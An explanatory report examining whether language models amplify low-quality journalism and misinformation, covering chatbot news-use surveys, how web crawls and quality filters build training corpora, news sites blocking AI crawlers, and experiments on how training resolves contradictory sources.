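# Could language models degrade the information ecosystem by amplifying low-quality journalism, misinformation and opinion?

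## What the worry is and how published text reaches an AI answer

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of documents to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and search engines use them to write summaries above their links. People ask these systems what happened in an election, whether a vaccine is safe, or which side is right about a tax. The models learned to answer from published text, which includes careful reporting, weak commentary, propaganda and social media posts. Researchers disagree about whether the models pass on the weak material and whether doing so damages the information ecosystem, meaning the people, outlets, platforms and tools through which a society produces, shares and checks information.

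### How many people get news from chatbots

Getting news from chatbots is still uncommon in the US but growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Only 3% did so often, 65% never did, and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Of the 5,166 adults surveyed, 63% got news from television at least sometimes (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) puts the share for search engines at seven in ten. A smaller Verasight poll of 1,690 US adults in June 2026 also found little daily use of chatbots for news, as its title indicates (*AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source*).

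Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across 48 countries and territories, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Users are mostly young (17% of the youngest age group against 5% of the oldest) and already keen on news. The companion chapter, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), shows no increase in the United States, whereas Pew found a rise from 9% to 15%. Both may be right, since the institute counts weekly use and published in June, while Pew asked in late August about use "at least sometimes".

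These figures leave out people who never open a chatbot but still see AI text. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Much of what they see will not be news, because Google doesn't show summaries for most searches about breaking stories. But much of the information that matters here doesn't feel like news to the person asking. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes surveys in six countries in which 9% of people used AI for news, while 38% had used it in the past week to get information of some kind. A question about vaccine safety or rent control would probably count toward the larger figure. Questions about voting remain rarer, with 8% of US adults asking a chatbot about the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026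 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

### The worry

Readers give the same sentence different weight in a news agency report, an angry column or an anonymous post, often without noticing. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), a paper on the cultural effects of generative AI, says that on an ordinary page of search results "a claim arrives marked by its origin", so a reader can take a line of Jane Austen differently from a Reddit post on the same theme. A language model blends its sources before it writes anything, so the origin is lost. According to the paper, this loss results from how the technology works, and a better interface would not repair it.

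The models' style makes the loss worse. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as Information Sources* that the models write in a standard, formal register that can sound authoritative regardless of the quality of the content, and that their habit of answering in lists suggests an unintended completeness and order of importance. So a model may repeat a poor editorial's argument in better prose, without the features that made the original recognisable as an editorial.

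In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain small factual errors, misleading references and bias. A single answer may do little harm, but they fear that many such answers will slowly degrade and homogenise knowledge, and they want the law to oblige developers to reduce careless speech. Unlike older fears about propaganda, their concern does not depend on anyone lying. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises a more basic objection from Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, that presenting a language model as a search engine may be a category error.

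### The sceptical reply

Sceptics answer that this picture leaves out most of what developers do. Developers use rules or classifiers to decide which web documents enter the training data, and later train the model further on examples of good answers. Learning to predict text can also lead a model to favour better-supported claims, because independent accounts of a real event tend to agree with one another and with the rest of the record, while invented accounts tend to differ. This argument is weaker where many sites copy one false story word for word, and weaker still in a data void, a subject on which little reliable text exists.

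If a chatbot mainly replaces a search page or a video feed, its mistakes do damage only to the extent that they exceed those its users would have met there. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used way of getting news, at 54% of people across the Reuters Institute's markets, ahead of television (52%) and news organisations' own sites and apps (51%). According to Simon, people who use AI for information report a larger drop in their use of search engines than in their use of news. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is, which suggests that these users still care where information comes from. The best systems correctly answer more than nine in ten multiple-choice questions about the day's news, though they do much worse when the question itself contains an error.

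Simon, Altay and Mercier's *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), an earlier statement of the sceptical case, bears on the problem less directly than its title suggests because it is about misinformation that people make with AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* reports one of its arguments, that personalised falsehoods persuade few people because most never pay attention to them. This is a good argument about unsolicited posts, but it applies poorly to chatbots, where the reader has asked the question and is waiting for the reply.

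Much of the disagreement therefore depends on trust. An unreliable feed does limited harm to people who know it is unreliable. The Reuters Institute reports that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Yet Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they run into inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Users seem to trust chatbot news with some exceptions, much as people trust a newspaper. Surveys can't establish whether the claims they doubt are the inaccurate ones.

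### What a good answer looks like

"Contested" covers several different situations, and an answer that suits one of them can be a failure in another. Immigration supplies examples of each.

Some contested claims are false, and anyone can check them. For example, noncitizens cannot legally vote in US presidential elections. If a user asks why Congress gave them the right to vote, a good answer first corrects the false premise. Giving an even-handed survey of "both views" would be a mistake.

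Other disputes divide people who know the evidence well. Economists disagree about how much immigration lowers the wages of native workers with little schooling, partly because they choose different comparison groups and time spans. A good answer includes the range of estimates, the reasons they differ, and the conclusion most of the evidence supports, if there is one. A single number presented with confidence would mislead readers even if it came from a respectable study.

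How many immigrants a country should admit is a question of values. Evidence is relevant, but people who accept the same evidence still disagree about what they owe to strangers and to fellow citizens. A good answer to such a question describes the main positions in terms their holders would accept, keeps the factual claims in them accurate, and lets the reader decide. Real questions tend to mix facts and values. Answering "Is immigration bad for workers?" requires an estimate of the effect on wages and a judgement about whose wages matter most, and a careful answer separates the two.

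The quality of an answer also has four parts, and an answer can be good in some and poor in others. Accuracy is whether the statements are true. Sourcing is whether the answer rests on reliable material and lets the reader see which material it used. Balance is whether it gives the competing positions the weight that the evidence, or the disagreement, warrants. Depth of reasoning is whether it explains how the evidence supports the conclusion, including what would count against that conclusion. A column or a chatbot's answer can be accurate in every sentence and still lack balance and depth of reasoning.

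Zhou and colleagues ran focus groups that show how much a test of accuracy alone would miss. Ten public health professionals and ten members of the public looked at answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries on vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence. Misinformation was only one of nine types of low-quality information that the researchers identified from the discussions. The others included exaggeration, bias, oversimplified answers, the omission of critical details and the wrong ordering of priorities. One professional objected to the advice that a victim of abuse should set clear boundaries, which sounds sensible but can provoke the abuser. Experts on partner violence also considered an answer harmful if it left out a safety plan, even if the rest was correct. The study had only twenty participants and a handful of demonstrations, so it can show that such faults exist but not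 how common they are.

### From publication to answer

Published text can shape an answer in three ways. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents called the training corpus. In post-training, developers use example answers and people's preferences to turn the model into an assistant. In retrieval, the finished system looks up documents, usually by web search, when someone asks a question.

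The disputed share of the world's merchant seafarers who are Indian illustrates the difference. In February 2026 a BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, while a figure of 10–12% circulated widely elsewhere. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou's account for Stanford HAI of a test of six chatbots on same-day news, describes how one chatbot handled a question about this share. It documents only the retrieval stage, so how the two training stages would treat such a figure is inferred here from how training works.

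In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Given a stretch of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows steeply as p falls toward zero. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty. Suppose that sentences about the share of Indian seafarers continue with "10" nine times in ten and with "7" once. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the two cases, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "10" a probability of 0.9 and "7" a probability of 0.1.

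That calculation depends on how often a claim appears in the training text and includes no check on whether the claim is true. A hundred sites that copy one press release can count a hundred times unless developers remove the duplicates. Context also matters. If shipping newsletters give the figure as 10 and BBC reports give it as 7, the model can lower its penalty by learning to predict different numbers in different kinds of prose, so it keeps some trace of the source even without a label. A model that finished training before February 2026 could not have learned the BBC's figure from that article, and could at most have learned the older numbers.

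Post-training works on whole answers. People, or other models following written guidelines, write examples of good replies and choose between pairs of replies, and further training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. For the seafarer question, one reply might say "about 10%", while another might say that published figures run from 7% to 12% and name who published each. A rater who knows nothing about shipping cannot tell which number is right and will judge by clarity, tone and length, which may favour the shorter reply. Guidelines that reward attribution will push the model towards the second. Post-training adds little new information about seafarers. It mostly affects which of its possible answers the model gives, and it produces much of the even, neutral voice that worries the critics.

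Retrieval gives the model text to work from without changing its weights. The system turns the question into a search, gives the model passages from the pages it finds along with the question, and has the model write an answer from them. In the documented case, the search missed the BBC Hindi article and returned an English-language industry portal with the 10–12% figure. The chatbot answered 10%, which was marked wrong because the question was about the BBC's report. Across the whole test, over 70% of the wrong answers came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. When a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always extracted the right answer.

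Answering a factual dispute with "10%" hides the disagreement and doesn't address whether the two figures count the same people. Stanford HAI notes that in cases of this type, the chatbots gave little or no indication that they had switched to a different source. Retrieval can in principle restore the attribution that pretraining removes, since a reader can follow a link and see who is speaking. *AI is (not) the new* accepts this only in part, because the reader still sees the model's synthesis first and the source afterwards, if at all.

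The routes also differ in how quickly a mistake can be corrected. If the industry portal corrected its figure tomorrow, a chatbot that searches the web could use the new figure as soon as the search index was updated. The old figure would stay in the model's weights until the developer retrained the model, and perhaps longer, because uncorrected copies would still be on the web and could end up in the next training corpus.

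## Which news, opinion and social media text goes into training

An uncorrected figure on the web can affect a model's weights only if it ends up in the training corpus. Most text in these corpora comes from crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The nonprofit Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. Each contains roughly 2 billion items, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of the archive by disinformation researchers at the Atlantic Council. Many models from outside the largest laboratories depend on these crawls.

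No crawler can fetch the whole web, so Common Crawl has to choose which pages to save, and developers later discard most of what it collects. According to Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Common Crawl chooses mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is high when many other sites lead to a given site within a few links. A site can score high without being useful. Across 5.7 million sites, Ostendorff found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how much of a site Common Crawl had fetched and the share of its pages that passed a strict quality filter.

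### From crawl to corpus

Commercial developers rarely describe this stage in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does so for its open model Olmo 3. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the number of web documents left after each step, starting from 104 Common Crawl releases that run to the end of 2024.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawls | 252.6 billion |
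| Applying simple rules | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selecting by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty survives filtering. The simple rules drop spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that aren't in English. None of these rules filters for accuracy, so a well-formatted false article passes them all.

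Removing duplicates takes away much of the advantage that mass copying would give to a press release or propaganda, but it also reduces a news agency report that a hundred newspapers print to one copy. The Olmo developers cite earlier work in which pages with many copies tended to be better, and they accept losing that sign of quality. When copies differ slightly, they keep the one that the crawler saved last, so an aggregator's version may replace the original publisher's. Versions of a story in quite different words all stay in the training data.

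The developers then sort the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To set each topic's weight, they train many very small models on different mixtures and score them on a set of tests. They use the scores to fit equations that predict how any mixture would perform, then choose the mixture with the best predicted performance. Within a topic, they take more text from the higher quality levels and repeat some of it. The tests emphasize science, medicine, mathematics and code. The weight of political text depends on how much it helps with such tests, and the developers do not list fairness to the sides of a dispute among their priorities.

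Web pages make up 76.1% of the final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, academic documents 13.6%, code 6.9% and Wikipedia 0.04%. News is counted among the web pages, along with opinion columns, blogs and forum threads, and has no separate category.

### News, opinion and forum text in open corpora

The Washington Post (2023) published the best-known inventory of a training corpus by publisher, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It ranked the websites in C4, which Google made by filtering a single Common Crawl release from April 2019. C4 helped train Google's T5 and Facebook's LLaMA. Google doesn't offer C4 for download, so the newspaper used a copy that the Allen Institute had re-created, according to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*.

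Five of the ten largest sites were news outlets: the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the Guardian, Forbes and HuffPost. Weaker sources also ranked highly, including the Russian state outlet RT at number 65, Breitbart at 159 and the anti-immigration site VDARE at 993. More than half a million personal blogs supplied 3.8% of the text that the newspaper could categorise. The message board 4chan ranked below number four million. Facebook and Twitter prohibit scraping, which keeps their posts out of most such corpora.

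Even highly ranked news sites can make up a small share of a training corpus. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined OpenWebText, an open replica of the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. The BBC and the Guardian each accounted for 1.5% of its documents, Reuters for 1.1% and the Daily Mail for 0.77%. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, so social media influenced which pages were included but didn't supply much of the text.

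Newer inventories sort text by subject. *Olmix* (2026) lists about 611 billion tokens on politics in DCLM, a large open corpus, compared with 427 billion on science, mathematics and technology and 393 billion on health. The politics category would include both news reports and opinion. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) also labels pages by form, with separate categories for news articles, personal blogs and question-and-answer forums. Comment sections share a category with discussion forums because the language model that assigned the labels had difficulty distinguishing them. The labels can help a developer find comment threads, but Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that the labels do not capture factual errors.

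No comparable inventory exists for the corpora behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Experts told The Washington Post that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted work in it. AI companies also license text that no crawl contains. Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge companies for its data, and it has since sold access to Google and OpenAI. OpenAI has also signed agreements with the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. The terms are largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much licensed journalism goes into training or how much weight it gets.

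### What a quality filter measures

The usual quality filter is a classifier, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes how it works. A developer picks some documents as examples of high quality and trains a small program to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. The program scores each new page by how likely it is to belong with the good examples, and the developer keeps the top k percent. "Quality" here means resemblance to the examples. Ostendorff defines it as a page's predicted usefulness for training, not its intrinsic merit.

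The choice of examples used to train a filter therefore strongly affects which pages it keeps. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. The Olmo 3 developers used chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. FineWeb-Edu, another common filter, learned from a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. Such filters may keep a page about a war or a tax because it reads like a textbook or a chatbot's reply.

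In early work on whose writing such filters favour, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Papers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, but the separate effects were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and all the background factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above one about food. Doubling the length added 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

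They also scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no significant difference. The comparison is crude because the ratings apply to outlets rather than individual articles, and unreliable outlets also print true stories. But if the filter's scores were even loosely related to accuracy, the two groups should have scored somewhat differently.

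*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) is a newer test of whether presentation alone affects scores. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the content. Three current filters all gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. At a common threshold, between 5% and just over 7% of pages failed in their original form but passed once rewritten. FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Part of the fault lies in the language-model ratings that FineWeb-Edu's filter learned from. On 100 pages chosen for their large jumps in score, human raters gave marks 0.77 points lower than the language model did, on a scale that runs to 5.

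These results make it likely that a filter will admit a smoothly written but badly argued editorial and exclude a rough but truthful account. The GPT-3 filter lowers an eyewitness account's score for being brief and for using "I." None of these researchers compared two such texts directly, though, and filters do remove a lot of worthless material. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers read the pages at each end of their rankings and found knowledge-rich, well-structured text at the top and poorly written or uninformative text at the bottom.

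Models trained on filtered text also score higher on standard tests. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters and found that FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the average score from 51.6% to 54.2%, while DCLM's raised it to 55.1%. They then chose pages at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's filter selects. This recovered 84% of the filter's gain, so most of the gain came from the mix of topics and formats rather than from picking better pages within each. The same test for DCLM's filter recovered 35% of its gain. Both filters increased the share of pages about politics and pages from question-and-answer forums, and DCLM's kept far more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu's.

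Developers could also filter for reliability. *CrediBench* (2025) combines a site's text, its links and their changes over time to predict whether the site is credible, with 85% accuracy compared with 56% for earlier methods. But in Ostendorff's survey of published pipelines, nearly all quality signals come only from the page's text. The main exceptions are blocklists of certain kinds of site and collections that start from links shared on social media.

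### Which news sites refuse AI crawlers

A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which names crawlers and the pages each is asked not to visit. Compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. They took both lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers rate outlets by hand, and searched the files for 63 AI crawlers.

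Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. About a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid file. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average and the misinformation sites 0.77. Archived copies show that the share of reputable sites barring a crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Some publishers clearly follow the news about crawlers. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt files, 26 reputable sites went from partly allowing it to barring it.

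Reputable sites are generally more popular than misinformation sites, and popular sites have more staff to maintain rules against AI crawlers. In the study, the two groups looked alike among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but differed among less visited ones, so popularity alone does not explain the gap. This evidence is weak because only 45 misinformation sites had barred any AI crawler.

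A site can also refuse a crawler's request, whatever its robots.txt file contains. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by sending requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. ClaudeBot was refused by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites, and Anthropic-AI by 18.0% and 10.2% respectively. The 60% and 9% figures describe what sites ask for in robots.txt, and the difference in what a crawler can actually fetch may be much smaller.

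Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, found a similar pattern for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Of the 500 news sites with the most engagement, 414 had high ratings, and 67% of those barred at least one of seven AI crawlers. Only 23 had low ratings, and two of those (9%), including MSNBC, barred a crawler. Brewster and colleagues concluded that AI models must rely disproportionately on low-quality news sites. Their data do not establish this, because they counted which sites barred crawlers and did not measure what developers collected. The article discloses that NewsGuard licenses its data to AI companies.

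### Whether training data is getting worse

If every site whose robots.txt file bans at least one AI crawler were closed to all of them, 1,391 reputable and 627 misinformation sites in the sample would remain open. Misinformation sites would then make up 31% of the open sites, compared with 17% of all working sites. These shares don't measure the change in training data, because sites differ enormously in how much text they contribute and news is only one part of a corpus.

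Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took a corpus selected by FineWeb-Edu's filter and removed every document from sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers in January 2025. This shrank the corpus by 8%. The shares of news articles and science pages fell somewhat, the share of personal blogs rose, and the other proportions hardly changed.

Most developers who use Common Crawl's archive lose less than that. Common Crawl follows the robots.txt file in place on the day of the crawl, and its archive goes back to 2008, so if a newspaper barred crawlers in 2024, years of its articles remain in earlier releases. Copies of articles also remain on other sites. Even after the removal, 0.267% of documents shared a run of fifty words with New York Times articles, down from 0.354%.

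Fan and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. Average scores on ten general tests were 42.5% with the full corpus, 42.8% without the barred sites, and 42.6% with 1,158 news publishers also removed. Removing the publishers didn't lower scores on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time either. However, models trained without the barred sites did worse on claims altered to deceive them, and Fan and colleagues suspect that newspaper articles help a model to resist such claims.

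If the concern is misinformation, that exception may matter more than the averages. The models were also tiny by current standards. They scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%, so a loss that would show up in a larger model could easily fail to appear in these.

In May 2025, 48% of reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3% of misinformation sites. Articles that a site published before barring the crawler may still be in older crawls, but those it publishes in 2026 won't be. If blocking does damage training data, the damage should therefore appear first in what models learn about recent events, though chatbots can partly make up for it by searching the web.

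A publisher can block every crawler and still license its archive to a developer for a fee, but the robots.txt study would count it as closed. Brewster and colleagues note that many publishers block crawlers because they want to be paid in this way. Journalism also stays in the corpus when crawlers ignore robots.txt. Brewster and colleagues say PerplexityBot and ClaudeBot have done this, while Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite research in which the major crawlers mostly complied.

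Filtering after the crawl may remove much of the bad text the crawl collects, though for reasons other than falsehood. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from one Russian influence operation but could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, but a model can also learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

On this evidence, good journalism has become harder to collect, but nobody has shown that leading developers' training data has become less reliable. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues do not claim that it has, because they could not see any company's training data or check what its crawlers did.

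This could still get worse. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models a publisher's choice between staying open to an AI search engine and closing. An open publisher of quality θ earns r(1 − e)θ, where r is the income from visitors per unit of quality and e is the share of visits that AI answers replace. A closed publisher earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the income per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and direct readers, and κ is a fixed cost. A publisher stays open as long as θ[ω − r(1 − e)] ≤ κ.

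Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, r is 1, ω is 0.8 and κ is 0.2. No publisher leaves the open web until AI answers replace 40% of visits. When they replace 70%, every publisher with a quality above 0.4 has moved behind a wall, and the average quality of the open web has fallen. The best publishers leave first because the model assumes that better work earns more behind a wall. That assumption is plausible for a national newspaper with loyal subscribers, but less so for a careful local one. Higher licence fees raise ω, so publishers leave sooner, but developers who can pay still get the licensed text. The loss would then fall mainly on open corpora such as Olmo's.

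## How training settles contradictions between sources

However carefully a developer filters a training corpus, some of the documents left in it will contradict each other. Pretraining has no step that decides between them. It only lowers the model's average penalty, called the loss, over the T tokens of the training text:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. As with the seafarer figures, the formula doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

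Models still answer most simple factual questions correctly, including many that websites answer in conflicting ways. One reason, which the sceptics also give, is that wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Another is that true and false statements tend to appear in different places, which gives a model a way to tell them apart. Neither pattern helps much when many respectable-looking pages repeat the same false claim.

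### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides the best-known early evidence that language models repeat popular misconceptions. It contains 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health, law and politics, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis and that cold weather shows global warming is a hoax.

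Lin and colleagues call these answers "imitative falsehoods", false statements that the training loss rewards because they are likely in the training text. Other mistakes occur because the model failed to learn a skill such as multiplication. GPT-3, for example, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643). A model that learns its training text better should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but repeat more misconceptions.

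The results fitted that prediction. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it will shatter, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question. The 58% figure overstates how well GPT-3 did, because "no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

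These figures are weak evidence of how models answer ordinary questions, because for just over half of the set, Lin and colleagues discarded any question that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. This filtering might also have favored questions whose wording happened to confuse large models. But larger models did better on control questions that were worded the same way and had no misconception behind them, so the misconceptions probably caused most of the errors.

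These scores are out of date. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the test's creators, the most capable models now often score highest. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, probably came close to the human score on a new version with two options per question. The creators made this version because the old multiple-choice format was easy to game. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) had shown that a few simple rules, applied to the answers without the question, could pick the right one 79.6% of the time. The new answer pairs still contain some clues. *Judging by the cover*, a later audit, found that 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

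The questions have also been public since 2021, so training data may include discussions of them. And today's chatbots go through extensive post-training, which Lin and colleagues recommended over simply making models larger. Their higher scores therefore don't show that predicting text has become a better guide to truth.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Many people repeat the same misconception about knuckles, whereas hasty or careless writers tend to make different mistakes. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the two cases by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions.

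Suppose that half the documents answering a question give the right answer, and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. It will favour the right answer over any single wrong one, even though nothing in its training rewarded truth. A chatbot that always gave its most likely answer would therefore be correct.

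To find out whether training adds anything to this effect, Krestnikov compares the right answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that copies frequencies scores 0.5 on this measure, whatever N is. A score above 0.5 means the model gives the correct answer more probability than copying frequencies would.

The main training corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus, each solved once correctly and once with an error. In one version, the errors were random. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but the faulty solution has an error in the last step and gives 2x + 11. In the other version, the faulty solutions to every problem of a given type followed the same incorrect rule. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c. Under that rule, the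 answer to the example is always 2x + 5.

| Model size (parameters) | Comparisons with a single random error that the correct answer wins | Share of the correct answer against all random errors | Share of the correct answer against one consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

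In the model with 86 million parameters, the correct answer has a real but modest advantage over random errors. Its share is 59.0%, whereas copying the frequencies in the training text would give 50%. Comparing the correct answer with one error at a time makes this advantage look about four times as large. Smaller models put some of their probability on answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favour errors. In a related test, the smallest model scored only 64.1% even when its training text contained no errors.

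Against one consistent false rule, the correct answer has no advantage at any model size. Its share falls slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models assign more probability to shorter texts. Among solutions of equal length, its share ranges from 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov repeated the comparison on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against the consistent rule, with no sign that larger models did better.

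When one side was more common than the other, the models mostly favoured it. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% used it, the figure rose to 90%. Random errors had less influence, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a 36.1% share, above its 20% share of the text.

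Varied errors can still do harm. In another experiment, the errors differed from problem to problem, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined which error appeared, a pattern that a model can learn. The share of the correct answer fell to 43–45% in the larger models, although it remained well ahead of the specific error that fit the pattern. The harm seems to depend on whether the model can predict how a text will go wrong.

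Krestnikov had earlier offered a more ambitious explanation, that training favours whichever set of answers the model can compress into the shortest description. True answers follow from a few rules, while random mistakes have to be memorised one by one. The main evidence was that replacing one false rule with two raised the correct answer's win rate in single comparisons from 47% to 79%. But its share against all the errors together hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the increase came from splitting the errors between two rules. In a second test, making a false rule more complicated did not raise the share either. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim and now treats compression only as the idea that prompted the experiments. In one unexplained exception from the second test, a single consistent false rule did lose to the correct answer, 44.4% to 55.6%.

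### From mathematics to news

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, so applying these results to journalism means extrapolating from small models trained mostly on mathematics. Suppose a factory fire kills 31 people. Half of the reports give the right figure, and the rest, written in a hurry, say 27, 29, 33 or 40. A model that copied these frequencies would still answer 31, because the wrong figures split the remaining probability.

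If an early report says 40 and other sites rewrite it without checking, the wrong figure becomes as common as the right one, and the loss does not favour 31. If the rewrites outnumber the corrections, the model will probably learn 40. Removing duplicates may make this worse, because it cuts identical copies of a correct agency report to one but keeps the reworded versions of the false story.

An experiment on ordinary prose gives this some support. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made altered versions that consistently replaced one name with another, such as France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in 46–49% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. The experiment is an extreme case, because few false stories change every related fact to match.

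Most false stories conflict with something else on record. A false death toll of 40, for example, conflicts with the hospital's count and the list of names at the memorial. In one version of the consistent false rule, Krestnikov added checks to the training text that linked one kind of problem to another. The correct answer then won 70.9% of comparisons in the smallest model, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter model, up from 51.4%. Krestnikov measured this only by single comparisons, which can exaggerate the effect, but the result fits the sceptics' argument that a false claim has to compete with the rest of the record as well as with its direct denial.

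That protection depends on other documents mentioning the claim's consequences. A false vote count contradicts other published numbers, but a false story about why a minister resigned may contradict nothing in print. The protection doesn't extend to opinions, because a question about values has no single correct answer for errors to scatter around.

### Learning which sources are reliable

A model can also learn to weigh a claim by where it appears. Relying on a source that usually agrees with other documents helps the model predict those documents, which lowers the loss. For example, a Wikipedia article probably helps a model predict a wider range of text than a 4chan post does (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*).

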